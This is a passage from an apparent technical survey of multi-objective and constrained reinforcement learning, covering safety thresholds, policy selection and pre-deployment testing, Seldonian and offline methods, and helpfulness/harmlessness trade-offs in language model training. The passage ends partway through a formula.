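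- Constrained training can be hard. Estimates of the violation are noisy, the multipliers may oscillate, and damping adds settings to tune. They reply that a fixed penalty leaves the same noisy problem and moves the difficulty into choosing the weight.
- A model that meets its limit on the training data may break it on new data. They agree, and note that penalties are no better in this respect.

The third objection is more serious for reinforcement learning than they acknowledge. Damping helps when there is a continuous range of solutions to settle on, as with $x$, but in the monitoring task and the robot example, the multipliers cycle between policies that have nothing in common.

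### Putting safety first

Setting a safety limit means choosing a number, but sometimes nobody knows how safe the agent can be. Designers can rank the objectives instead. Under this lexicographic order, the agent maximises the top objective and uses the next one only to break ties.

Skalse and colleagues give two families of algorithms for this. In the first, the agent keeps a Q-value for each objective. In every state it:

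1. keeps the actions whose Q-value on the top objective is within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the best;
2. among those, keeps the actions within $\tau$ of the best on the next objective;
3. continues down the list and picks any action that is left.

They prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in finite problems, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the tolerance $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' true values. Nobody knows that gap in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove only that the loss on each of the top two objectives is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, and give no bound for objectives further down the list. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound allows a loss of 10 on safety, the robot's entire safety range.

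The second family of methods uses policy gradients. It trains on the highest-priority objective, records the level it reaches, and then trains on the next objective with a Lagrangian penalty if performance on the first falls below that level. In practice, both stages run at once at different speeds.

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods, using ten runs each. In a pole-balancing task with a safe zone, the Q-value version was among the safer methods and earned the most reward of that group. On a grid with dangerous squares, it was the safest method but earned no reward, much like policy C. The two gradient versions were as safe as most of the other methods there and earned more reward than them. In the last task, driving through a busy junction, every method crashed about as often as a driver acting at random, but they learned to reach the destination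 more often.

The paper calls this last result graceful failure, since the agent moves on to the second objective when the first is too hard. This is wrong for a safety requirement, because a car that cannot learn to avoid crashes should not go on to learn to arrive on time. Constrained training gives some warning of this problem, as a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can meet the limit.

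Strict priority also gives more safety than most owners want. For the delivery robot, it selects C, because under this rule no number of extra parcels can make up for any loss of safety.

### Thresholds, and where Q-learning fails

Thresholded lexicographic order is the usual compromise. Each objective except the last has a threshold $\tau_i$, beyond which further improvement doesn't count. To compare two policies, we cap their values and read the lists from left to right:

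$$\left(\min(V_1, \tau_1),\ \dots,\ \min(V_{K-1}, \tau_{K-1}),\ V_K\right)$$

With safety first and a threshold of 3, the values, now written as (safety, task), become (0, 10) for A, (3, 4) for B and (3, 0) for C. B and C tie on safety, and B is selected because it does better on the task. When a policy can meet every threshold, this method gives the same answer as a constrained problem. When none can, the results differ, since a limit of 12 on safety has no solution, while a threshold of 12 selects C, the safest policy available.

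*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) distinguishes thresholds from slacks. A threshold is a fixed limit, such as "get there in 30 minutes", while a slack is defined relative to the best the agent can do, such as "take at most 20% longer than the fastest route".

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning applies the order to individual actions. In *gTLO*, Dornheim (2022) describes an agent that learns a vector of Q-values for each action, caps each value at its threshold, and takes the action whose capped vector ranks first in the order. Dornheim adds that the method suits only tasks that end and that give rewards for the thresholded objectives only at the end.

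Ranking the objectives and setting a threshold for the first can still fail. Tercan and Prabhu use a maze in which the agent should reach a goal and, subject to that, avoid bad tiles. Reaching the goal gives a reward equal to the threshold, and nothing else counts towards the first objective. With discounting, only the last step before the goal has a Q-value as high as the threshold. Everywhere else the Q-values fall short, so the agent takes the quickest route to the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal within reach meets the threshold, so the agent avoids bad tiles but may never reach the goal.

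Their alternative adjusts the whole policy with gradients. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and changes each step so that it doesn't lower the more important ones. On a maze of this kind, the method found policies with a 90% success rate in 4 of 10 runs, and in 7 of 10 when avoiding bad tiles was the top priority. This shows the problem is solvable, but the method failed in up to six of ten runs, which is too often to rely on it for safety.

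### When transitions are random

Random transitions cause a different failure, which Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, found with a tiny problem called Space Traders. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. It can take one of three routes each way:

| Route | Outward: success | Outward: average time | Return: success | Return: average time |
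|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct (pirates) | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The owner wants the fastest plan that succeeds more than 88% of the time on average. That plan takes the direct route out and the indirect route back, with a 90% success rate and an average time of $5.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14.5$.

A Q-learner with a threshold of 0.88 does not find this plan. At planet B, the direct and indirect routes pass the threshold but teleporting does not, and the agent takes the direct route because it is faster. Given that choice, the overall chance of success from planet A is 90% for the indirect route, 81% for the direct route and 76.5% for teleporting, so only the indirect route passes. The agent therefore goes out indirectly and comes back directly. This also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9, so the plan the agent missed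 dominates it.

The agent goes wrong because it decides at planet B as if the trip had started there. A ship that reaches B has survived the outward leg, and its rewards so far don't show how risky that leg was. How much of the allowed failure rate the return leg can use depends on how often trips fail before reaching B, which the agent cannot know from its current state and past rewards alone.

Switching to a limit on every episode removes the inconsistency, but the ship then has to take the indirect route both ways, which takes a time of 22. Vamplew and colleagues also note that a mixture of two plans beats the best deterministic plan. If the ship teleports out and returns indirectly on 65% of trips, and takes the indirect route both ways on the rest, it succeeds 90.25% of the time, with an average time of 13.2.

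In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Kewen Ding and colleagues trained the standard learner 20 times on this problem. It found the best plan once and the dominated plan 13 times. When they shrank the learning rate during training to reduce noise, it settled on the dominated plan all 20 times. They then tried three repairs, still with a shrinking learning rate. These are the numbers of runs, out of 20, that found the best plan:

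| Method | Original | Extra stop on the direct route | Travel times swapped between legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 0 | – | – |
| Reward of −1 for a failed trip | 20 | 0 | – |
| Statistics about all episodes | 20 | – | 0 |
| Choosing a whole plan in advance | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The first two repairs solve the original problem but fail on a slight variation of it. Committing to a whole plan at the start works, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states. Three actions in each of ten states already give 59,049 deterministic policies. If the transition probabilities are known and random choice is acceptable, the linear program over visit frequencies avoids enumerating these plans, because a limit on an average is one more linear constraint. Policy-gradient methods also evaluate the policy as a whole, though they tend to produce randomized policies.

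### Low-impact agents

Limits and priorities protect only what the designer thought to measure. A low-impact agent has an additional objective that penalises changes to its surroundings in general, so a robot told only to deliver parcels is also penalised for knocking over a vase. Vamplew and co-workers studied such agents in 2021, treating the task and the impact as separate objectives.

One way to measure impact is with a function $\Phi(s)$ that gives the distance between the building's current state and its state at the start. The agent receives a penalty of $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ at each step. Without discounting, these penalties add up to the value of $\Phi$ at the end minus its value at the start, so a robot that moves a chair and puts it back has no total penalty for doing so, while one that breaks a vase still has a penalty at the end. If minimizing impact has strict priority, the robot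 stays in its bay. With a threshold, it can do its work as long as its total impact stays within the limit.

The 2021 work also showed that with a hard threshold, a small error in an estimated value can cause a large loss. Suppose one action is worth (10, 5) and another (8.5, 6), and the agent loses 100 points unless the first number exceeds 8.8. The first action is better, with a utility of 5. But if the agent overestimates the second action's first value by just 0.5, it sees (9, 6) and expects a utility of 6, but gets −94. With a weighted sum, a small error in the score can cause only a small loss. Ding and colleagues saw the effect in Space Traders, where choosing whole plans in advance found the best one in only 14 of 20 runs when the learning rate stayed constant. An engineer can reduce the danger by training for a stricter threshold than the one the agent has to meet.

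### Several objectives under a limit

A robot's owner may have one requirement, such as a safety limit, and several preferences, such as fast delivery and long battery life. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) defines the safe Pareto frontier as the set of policies that meet every limit and are not dominated by any other policy that does. A policy can be on this frontier without being on the ordinary one. For example, a reckless policy that is faster and uses less battery than a careful one dominates it on the ordinary frontier. If the reckless policy breaks the safety limit, it can no longer exclude the careful one from the safe frontier.

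At each iteration, Gu and colleagues' algorithm estimates the Q-values for every objective and every limit. If the policy roughly meets all the limits, the algorithm moves it in a direction that balances the objectives, much as multiple-gradient descent does. Otherwise it picks one violated limit and reduces that violation, ignoring the objectives until the policy is back within bounds. It uses no multipliers, which would need tuning and could oscillate. Gu and colleagues prove convergence for problems small enough to represent in a table, and report a better balance of reward and safety than two earlier methods on simulated robots.

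The guarantee is for a policy drawn at random from those that passed the check during training, and the limits apply to average costs. A careful owner would therefore test the drawn policy itself, episode by episode.

Dornheim's gTLO is useful when the limit is still under discussion, because it trains one network that takes the thresholds as an input. The owner can then set the minimum safety score to 2, 3 or 4 and compare the results without retraining. Since gTLO chooses actions by thresholded Q-values, it can fail in the same ways in environments with random transitions.

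## Choosing one policy and checking it before deployment

A Pareto front narrows the choice, but someone still has to pick the policy to deploy. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper on engineering design, argues that Pareto analysis helps people order and explore the alternatives but does not supply the measured preferences that would determine which one to choose. A team can choose and check a policy in five steps: discard the policies that miss a requirement, show the remaining ones with the exchange rates between their objectives, help the owner choose, test the choice on fresh data, and settle who may change it later.

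### Discarding policies that miss a requirement

Checking the requirements comes first, because a high score on another objective can make a small violation seem acceptable. The check is necessary even if the algorithm trained with constraints, because Lagrangian training can end with a policy that violates them.

Suppose the delivery robot has four deterministic policies, A (10, 0), E (9, 3), B (4, 4) and C (0, 10), where the second number is the safety score, and its owner wants a safety score of at least 3 every day. A is ruled out because it scores 0. If no policy met the limit, the team would have to train again or change the task, because quietly lowering the limit would defeat its purpose.

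If no useful policy can meet the limit every day, the owner may have to accept breaches on a small share of days, such as fewer than 1%. Screening is then imprecise. A policy that breaches the limit on 0.5% of days would be acceptable, but it has a 39% chance of at least one breach in 100 trial days, and a screen that allows no breaches would then reject it. That mistake is less serious than keeping a dangerous policy.

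### Showing the exchange rates

An exchange rate is the amount of one objective that a user loses for each unit gained on another. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. For the robot, moving towards safety along the front costs:

| Move | Safety gained | Task lost | Task lost per unit of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| E to B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B to C | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

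The rate jumps from 0.33 to 5 at E. Such a sharp bend is called a knee, and it is a natural place to look first, because moving away from it in either direction gives up a lot of one objective for a small gain in the other. The first row is worth showing even though A is ruled out, because the owner can see from it that meeting the requirement gives up one unit of task reward.

A knee is identified from the available policies without considering what the owner wants. An owner who values each unit of safety at 6 units of task reward should go past E. The exchange rates also depend on the units, as weights do, so the chart should state them in parcels and near misses.

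Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026), in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, use exchange rates to trim a front automatically. They rescale every objective to its range on the front, then cut off the ends where improving one objective by 1% of its range can worsen another by about 20% of its range. On a three-objective front for controlling heating and ventilation, this left 186 of 1,520 points.

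They also show that an automatic search for the knee can fail. A common method draws a plane through the best point for each objective and picks the point farthest from it. On the heating problem, the plane's tilt gave two of the three objectives negative weights, so the method rewarded higher costs and returned a dominated point. With the trimmed ends as reference points, it found a balanced compromise. But trimming can remove the safest policies, which often lie at a steep end of the front, so a team should apply its requirements before removing any policy for its poor exchange rate.

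### When there are too many policies to compare

A table is enough to compare four policies. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a survey of decision support, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) note that five objectives can produce hundreds of solutions, and even three or four objectives can overwhelm people. A common chart gives each objective a vertical axis and draws each policy as a line across the axes, but it becomes cluttered. Plotting each pair of objectives separately instead takes six plots for four objectives and 55 for eleven. In an experiment cited in the survey, Dy and co-workers compared four popular charts and found a limit on how many dimensions a person can consider at once.

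In *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), people bargained with an AI system over as many as seven issues, and their results got much worse as the number of issues grew. A display that helped them decide without telling them what to choose brought the agreements closer to the Pareto front, and it helped most when there were many issues.

Another remedy is to group similar policies. The survey describes clustering methods, and decision trees that produce readable rules for separating preferred solutions from the rest. Learned policies with similar scores can behave differently, so Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, cluster policies by behaviour as well as returns. A user can then look at a few types instead of every policy. *TREX* (2026) analyses a single policy and identifies the stretches of behaviour that drive its trade-off.

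Few of these tools have been carefully tested with users. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) is one exception, from a neighbouring field in which several agents learn to work together. Its 20 participants each saw summaries from a new method and an older one, and answered 12 questions about the agents' behaviour. They answered better with the new summaries, but rated them higher only for completeness. The participants were 22 or 23 years old on average, and the study tested how well they understood policies, which is easier than choosing a policy that will affect other people.

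Osika and colleagues found hardly any systematic research on who the decision-makers are or what help they need. Most tools suit engineers, but the decision may belong to a city council. The robot's owner would probably learn more from a short film of a typical day and the worst day under each policy than from any of these charts.

### Eliciting a choice

People find it easier to say that they prefer one policy to another than to give each a score, and their comparisons are also more stable over time. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, built a tool on this basis. It models the user's utility with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every policy. The tool works as follows:

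1. It starts from the guess that all objectives matter equally.
2. It shows two policies, and the user picks the better one.
3. It updates the model, allowing for mistakes in the answer.
4. It selects the policy with the largest expected improvement over the best so far.
5. The user compares this policy with the current favourite, or inserts it into a ranked list of all the policies seen.
6. The tool repeats steps 3 to 5 until the user is satisfied.

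The tool shows only policies that exist, so nobody ends up wanting an impossible one. It also adds some comparisons without asking anyone, such as that every policy is better than one with the worst score on every objective. In simulations, the initial guess sped up the search at first but later hindered it, so the tool drops the guess after a few questions.

In 100 simulated runs with five objectives, ranking led to better choices than pairwise comparison, especially when the simulated user made many mistakes. A ranked list also records how the losing policies compare with each other, which helps the model estimate the whole utility function more accurately.

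The difference in utility nearly vanished with real people. Fifty online workers chose among 50 invented job offers that varied in salary, probation period and days at home. In the one minute allowed for each type of question, they answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking questions. Ranking was the most popular type, though the workers found it slightly more work than pairwise questions and felt better understood by the pairwise version. Sorting offers into groups, a third option, was the least popular. All the workers were acting out a character whose tastes the researchers had described, so the study measured how quickly people can reach a known goal and provides little evidence about people who are still working out what they want.

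Zintgraf and colleagues then took the tool to Amsterdam's traffic department. They simulated two rush hours in one of the city's busiest areas under 256 settings of the traffic controls, with ten runs of each. There were eleven objectives, covering delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic. After they removed dominated settings, 75 remained, and two of the city's experts each picked one:

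| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking questions | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |

Both experts chose the same setting when ranking the options but different ones when comparing them in pairs, and both preferred ranking. This is one of the few published cases in which the responsible officials chose from a Pareto front themselves. Two people are too few to show that ranking is more reliable, and the paper doesn't report how the chosen setting performed on the street.

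### Searching interactively

When computing the whole front takes too long, the user can steer the search instead. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) reviews half a century of such methods. In reference-point methods, the user names a desired level for each objective and the computer finds an undominated solution near those levels. In NIMBUS, the user sees a solution and specifies which objectives should improve, which should stay as they are and which may get worse. NAUTILUS starts from a solution that is poor on every objective and improves them together, so the user sees when trade-offs become unavoidable. A preference-conditioned policy suits this kind of search because the user can try another trade-off without retraining.

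ParetoChat, which Ceyhan developed at the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, adds a language model interface to such methods. A manager might ask for a cheaper option that isn't much slower, and the model turns the request into settings for the optimiser. Ceyhan tested it with another language model in the manager's role and scored the results with a hidden utility function. ParetoChat needed to generate fewer solutions than the older methods, but the quality of its solutions was less consistent. In trials on past courier assignments, the model also mistranslated some requests. The system shows its interpretation of each request so the user can correct it. Users cannot add a new criterion partway through.

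Human steering can also make the front worse. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) compared searches led by a designer, by an algorithm, and by both together. The algorithm alone found the best fronts in all three applications. The joint search came second in two and did about as well as the designer in the third. The comparisons measured front quality, so a designer who ignored useless regions would have scored badly.

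### Testing the chosen policy on fresh data

The policy that looks best after a long search is often a lucky one. Suppose a team has 200 candidates, each of which breaks the safety limit in 2% of episodes, and tests each one for 100 episodes. Each candidate has a $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$ chance of showing no violations, so about 27 of the 200 will have a perfect record. The team may pick one of these and believe it is safe, although all 200 are equally unsafe.

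The remedy is to fix the choice and then test it on episodes that played no part in making it. If the true violation rate is at least $p$, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is at most $(1-p)^n$. When a team will judge $k$ policies and wants to be wrong about any of them at most 5% of the time, it needs

$$(1-p)^n \le \frac{0.05}{k}$$

To support a violation rate below 1%, this gives:

| Test | Clean episodes needed |
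|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | 299 |
| Up to three policies, tested in turn | 408 each |
| The best of 200, judged on the same data that selected it | 826 each |

Selecting a policy on one set of data and testing it on another also requires fewer episodes. Running each of 200 candidates for 100 episodes and then testing the selected one on 299 fresh episodes takes 20,299 episodes, compared with 165,200 for running every candidate for 826.

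The episode counts in the table allow no violations. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still fail the 299-episode test about one time in four. A team can decide beforehand to allow one violation, but it then needs 473 episodes. It must not add episodes after a failure until the total looks acceptable, and if it moves on to the runner-up, it must count that as another test.

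Supporting a claim that a disaster happens in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without one. If each episode lasts one working day, a single robot would need more than a century to complete them, so most of the testing has to happen in simulation. This figure holds only if the episodes are independent and resemble the ones the robot will meet in use.

### Seldonian algorithms

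Some algorithms include this kind of test in the training procedure. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The work appeared in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user supplies a measure $g$ of bad behaviour, which is above zero when a policy is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability $\delta$. An algorithm $a$ that receives data $D$ must then satisfy

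$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The probability is over the datasets the algorithm might receive, so with $\delta = 0.05$ it may return an unacceptable policy for at most 5% of them. If there is too little data or the requirement is impossible to meet, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", according to UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers' own website. The user only has to recognise bad outcomes, for example by marking blood sugar records that fall too low, and doesn't need to know what causes them.

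Their main example from reinforcement learning is insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. A policy sets the dose before each meal, and too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). In a detailed simulator, a standard algorithm often proposed policies that made hypoglycaemia more common, even though its reward function penalised hypoglycaemia. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment after three to six months of data. By the arithmetic above, 200 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1.5%. The algorithm avoided failures partly by leaving the treatment unchanged when the evidence was weak.

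Thomas and colleagues also predicted the grades of 43,303 students from entrance exams. Standard methods favoured men, with a gap of about 0.3 grade points between the average errors for men and women. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within the requested 0.05. Their guarantee is approximate because they use statistical tests whose assumptions hold only roughly.

### Improving a policy from logged data

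In a hospital, nobody can try out 200 candidates on patients. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, start from records of a baseline policy, such as the doctors' current practice, and look for a policy that is at least as good on every objective. Their method:

1. estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the records;
2. limits how far the new policy may move from the baseline, with tighter limits on actions that seldom appear in the records;
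3. requires that the change in each state should not lower the estimated value of any objective;
4. maximises the user's weighted sum within those limits.

A poor choice of weights can therefore waste an opportunity, but it shouldn't make any objective worse than it is today. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value of every objective falls by no more than

$$\frac{\epsilon\, v_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

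where $\epsilon$ sets the permitted distance from the baseline and $v_{\max}$ is the highest possible value. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a known baseline policy. It is also weak in practice. With the discount factor of 0.99 that they used and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the smallest in their main comparison, the formula permits a loss as large as $v_{\max}$ itself.

The experiments are more encouraging. On 100 random grids with pits to avoid, Satija and colleagues asked for a failure rate below 10%, where failure means doing worse than the baseline on either objective. With a suitable $\epsilon$, the method met this target with as few as 10 recorded episodes. A plain weighted sum often failed even with 2,000.

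They then used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective was survival, worth 100 for a patient who lived and −100 for one who died. The other penalised treatments that doctors had given fewer than ten times to patients in a comparable state.

| Policy | Weights (survival, familiar treatment) | Survival score | Penalty for rare treatments |
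|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum | 1, 0 | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | 1, 0 | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Weighted sum | 1, 1 | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | 1, 1 | 86.8 | 2.5 |

With all the weight on survival, the weighted sum doubled the use of rare treatments, while the safer method stayed close to the doctors' treatment choices. With equal weights, the two methods hardly differed, but Satija and colleagues say such a lucky choice of weights is rare.

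The survival scores are probably too high. A score of 97.7 means that about 99% of patients would live, compared with about 82% under the doctors. Nobody tried these policies on patients, and a gain this large more likely comes from errors in estimating results from old records than from better treatment. The policy trained only for survival also recommended vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in 562 of the 722 patient states in which doctors usually give none. The safer method, with equal weights, did so in 93. Satija and colleagues warn against treating any of the policies as ready for intensive care.

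### What the front leaves out

**A policy can cause harm that no objective measures.** Suppose the robot waits for the lift in front of a fire door. Neither score records this, and if every policy does it, comparing policies will not reveal it either. Thomas and colleagues say their framework does not address bad behaviour the user never considered. The best defence is to have people who know the building watch whole episodes and look for anything they would object to.

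The guarantees for insulin and sepsis both concern average totals, so they don't rule out rare disasters. A treatment could cause fewer mild episodes of low blood sugar but more fatal ones and still pass, unless researchers score severe episodes separately. In the final test, researchers should report the worst episodes as well as the average.

A policy that passes its tests can still fail when conditions change. If policy E is safe on dry floors but skids on wet ones, 299 days without an incident in a dry summer will not reveal the problem. Osika and colleagues distinguish ordinary randomness, where probabilities can be estimated from data, from deep uncertainty, where nobody knows the probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, planners list many possible futures without ranking them by likelihood and run each candidate policy in all of them. They can then check in how many futures a policy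 meets its thresholds, or how far it falls short of the best policy for each future.

**Disagreement among the people affected.** *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (2025) models four dams on the Nile, with objectives for irrigation in Egypt and Sudan, the water level behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and hydropower in Ethiopia. A Pareto front can show what each country would lose under each release plan, but the three countries' negotiations remain stalled because the front does not determine who should make concessions.

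Vamplew and colleagues discuss several ways to combine people's views in their 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment. They warn that a single utility function for everyone may just represent average preferences and neglect minorities, and that voting is slow and has well-known flaws. One alternative, the generalised Gini function, sorts the groups' utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. Suppose three groups in the robot's building rate E at 9, 8 and 1, and all three rate B at 5. E has the higher average and would win a vote. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, however, E scores 3.9 and B scores 5, so the generalised Gini function selects B.

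Somebody has to choose those weights too. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim et al., 2025) shows how to compute a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every rule in a family, ranging from maximizing the plain average of the groups' welfare to maximizing the welfare of the worst-off group. The groups can then debate a few actual policies. In the example, policies E and B would be enough.

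### Who may change the preference later

A set of policies or a conditioned network makes it easy to change the trade-off after deployment. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) proposes that the agent move in small steps, each time to the nearest policy on the front in the direction the user wants. The behaviour then changes gradually and without further learning, though a large change takes longer. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that watches its user's reaction after every action. If the user seems displeased, it apologises, revises its model of the user's preferences and switches policy.

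This convenience can undo the earlier checks. If A is still in the robot's memory, one step from E towards faster delivery selects A, which the owner rejected at the start. The deployed set should therefore contain only policies that passed the final test. If users can switch among five policies, the team has to test all five, and keeping the overall risk of error at 5% raises the requirement for each from 299 clean episodes to 459. A conditioned network that accepts any weights can produce countless untested policies, so the team should restrict it to the settings it has tested. Blending the parameters of two tested networks also produces an untested policy, which needs its own test before deployment.

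The right to change the setting also needs limits. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a self-driving car behaves differently depending on how someone ranks safety, comfort and reaching its destination. Passengers may reasonably choose more or less comfort, but other road users have a stake in how highly safety is ranked.

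For the delivery robot, a receptionist might be allowed to switch from E to B at any time, while only the building manager could switch it back to E. Adding a policy to the list would mean repeating the whole procedure with the people who use the corridors. The robot should also record who changed the setting and when. An agent that adapts to displeasure needs the same restrictions, because the displeased person may only be someone waiting for a parcel, with no authority to change the policy.

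## Trade-offs between helpfulness and safety in language models

Developers of chat assistants face a similar choice to the delivery robot's owner. They usually start with a language model that can already follow instructions, and ask people to compare pairs of its answers. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward arrives when the answer is complete. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits how much the language model's behaviour can change.

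Many teams train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness because the two often conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb help the person who asked but endanger other people, while a refusal avoids that danger but doesn't help the person. Scoring the two qualities separately, rather than combining them in one overall rating, lets developers change the trade-off without collecting new ratings.

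### Blending specialists

The most direct method is to train a separate model for every set of objective weights, but the compute required adds up quickly. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, needed 102 GPU hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model for eleven trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, needs only one specialist model per objective. For a user who wants 60% helpfulness and 40% harmlessness, it adds 0.6 times each parameter of the helpfulness specialist to 0.4 times the corresponding parameter of the harmlessness specialist. Both specialists must have the same architecture and start training from the same parameters.

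Averaging models' parameters does not necessarily average their behaviour, and training includes no check of how the blends perform. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an equal blend of two specialists based on Llama-3.1-8B, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The blend scored −0.68 on helpfulness, below both the helpfulness specialist (1.91) and the harmlessness specialist (−0.35).

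Bone Soups improves on this by training specialists on mixed objectives, such as 70/30 and 30/70. To serve a 60/40 request, it blends them three to one, since $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. Multi-objective decoding instead keeps the specialists separate and combines their predictions for each token, so every specialist has to run throughout the answer.

### Putting the preference in the prompt

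A single model conditioned on the desired trade-off removes the need to store a specialist model for each one. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) writes target scores into the prompt and trains the model to imitate answers that earned such scores, much as Pareto Conditioned Networks take a target return as input. RiC requires knowing the range of each reward in advance. Panacea puts the preference weights into the network as scaling factors in small added layers.

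Lee and colleagues proposed MAESTRO in October 2026. The method puts the reward weights in the prompt in plain English, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains the model on the matching weighted sum of rewards. It differs from other methods in how it chooses the reward weights for training.

Earlier methods draw the objective weights from a fixed distribution, often a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters $\alpha_i$ control whether the draws fall near the middle or the extremes. With two objectives, the chance that a given objective gets more than 90% of the weight is about 20% for $\alpha = (0.5, 0.5)$, 10% for $(1, 1)$ and 0.1% for $(5, 5)$. Lee and colleagues found that, of these three settings, $(5, 5)$ worked best for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness and worst for trading off humour against helpfulness.

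MAESTRO therefore changes the distribution during training:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}(\theta, \mathbf{w})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathbf{V}(\theta, \mathbf{w})$ for its average scores when the prompt asks for $\mathbf{w}$. Each round has two steps:

1. The algorithm collects answers for eight sampled preferences and estimates $g_i$, the rate at which the average score would change if $\alpha_i$ increased. It multiplies each $\alpha_i$ by $e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. This shifts practice towards preferences with low scores.
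2. It draws 64 preferences from the new distribution and trains the model on them with PPO.

The first step ranks answers within each batch instead of using raw rewards, so an objective with large rewards does not dominate the choice of preferences. The second step still uses raw rewards, so the meaning of "50% harmless" depends on their units.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on the same base model, LLaMA-2-7B, which dates from 2023. These are the training costs for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers:

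| Method | Models to keep | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | 11 | 101.9 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.8 |
| RiC | 1 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 1, plus parameters for each objective | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO needed about as much computation as one of the eleven separate runs. Over five random seeds, it had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives that the paper reports in detail, though Bone Soups did about as well on the pair of humour and helpfulness. In both BeaverTails tests, MAESTRO's lowest score across preferences was also higher than any rival's lowest score.

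The model seems to have learned to follow stated weights in general. Lee and colleagues trained it on one pair of objectives, then changed only the prompt to describe another pair. Its scores spanned a range four to five times as wide as the untrained base model's did with the same prompts.

A preference can have a low score without needing more practice. With the robot's policies A, B and C, the best possible weighted score is 10 at either extreme but only 5 at equal weights. Suppose a network earns 5 at equal weights but only 8 when safety has all the weight. MAESTRO's rule would shift practice towards equal weights, where the score can't improve. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible score would avoid this, but would require a good estimate of that score for each preference.

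### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For each pair of answers, it makes the model more likely to produce the preferred answer $y^+$ and less likely to produce the other, $y^-$, relative to the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

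Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far training can move the model.

MODPO extended this to several objectives in 2023. If people chose $y^+$ for its helpfulness, MODPO uses a reward model $r_2$ to account for harmlessness, replacing $m$ in the loss with

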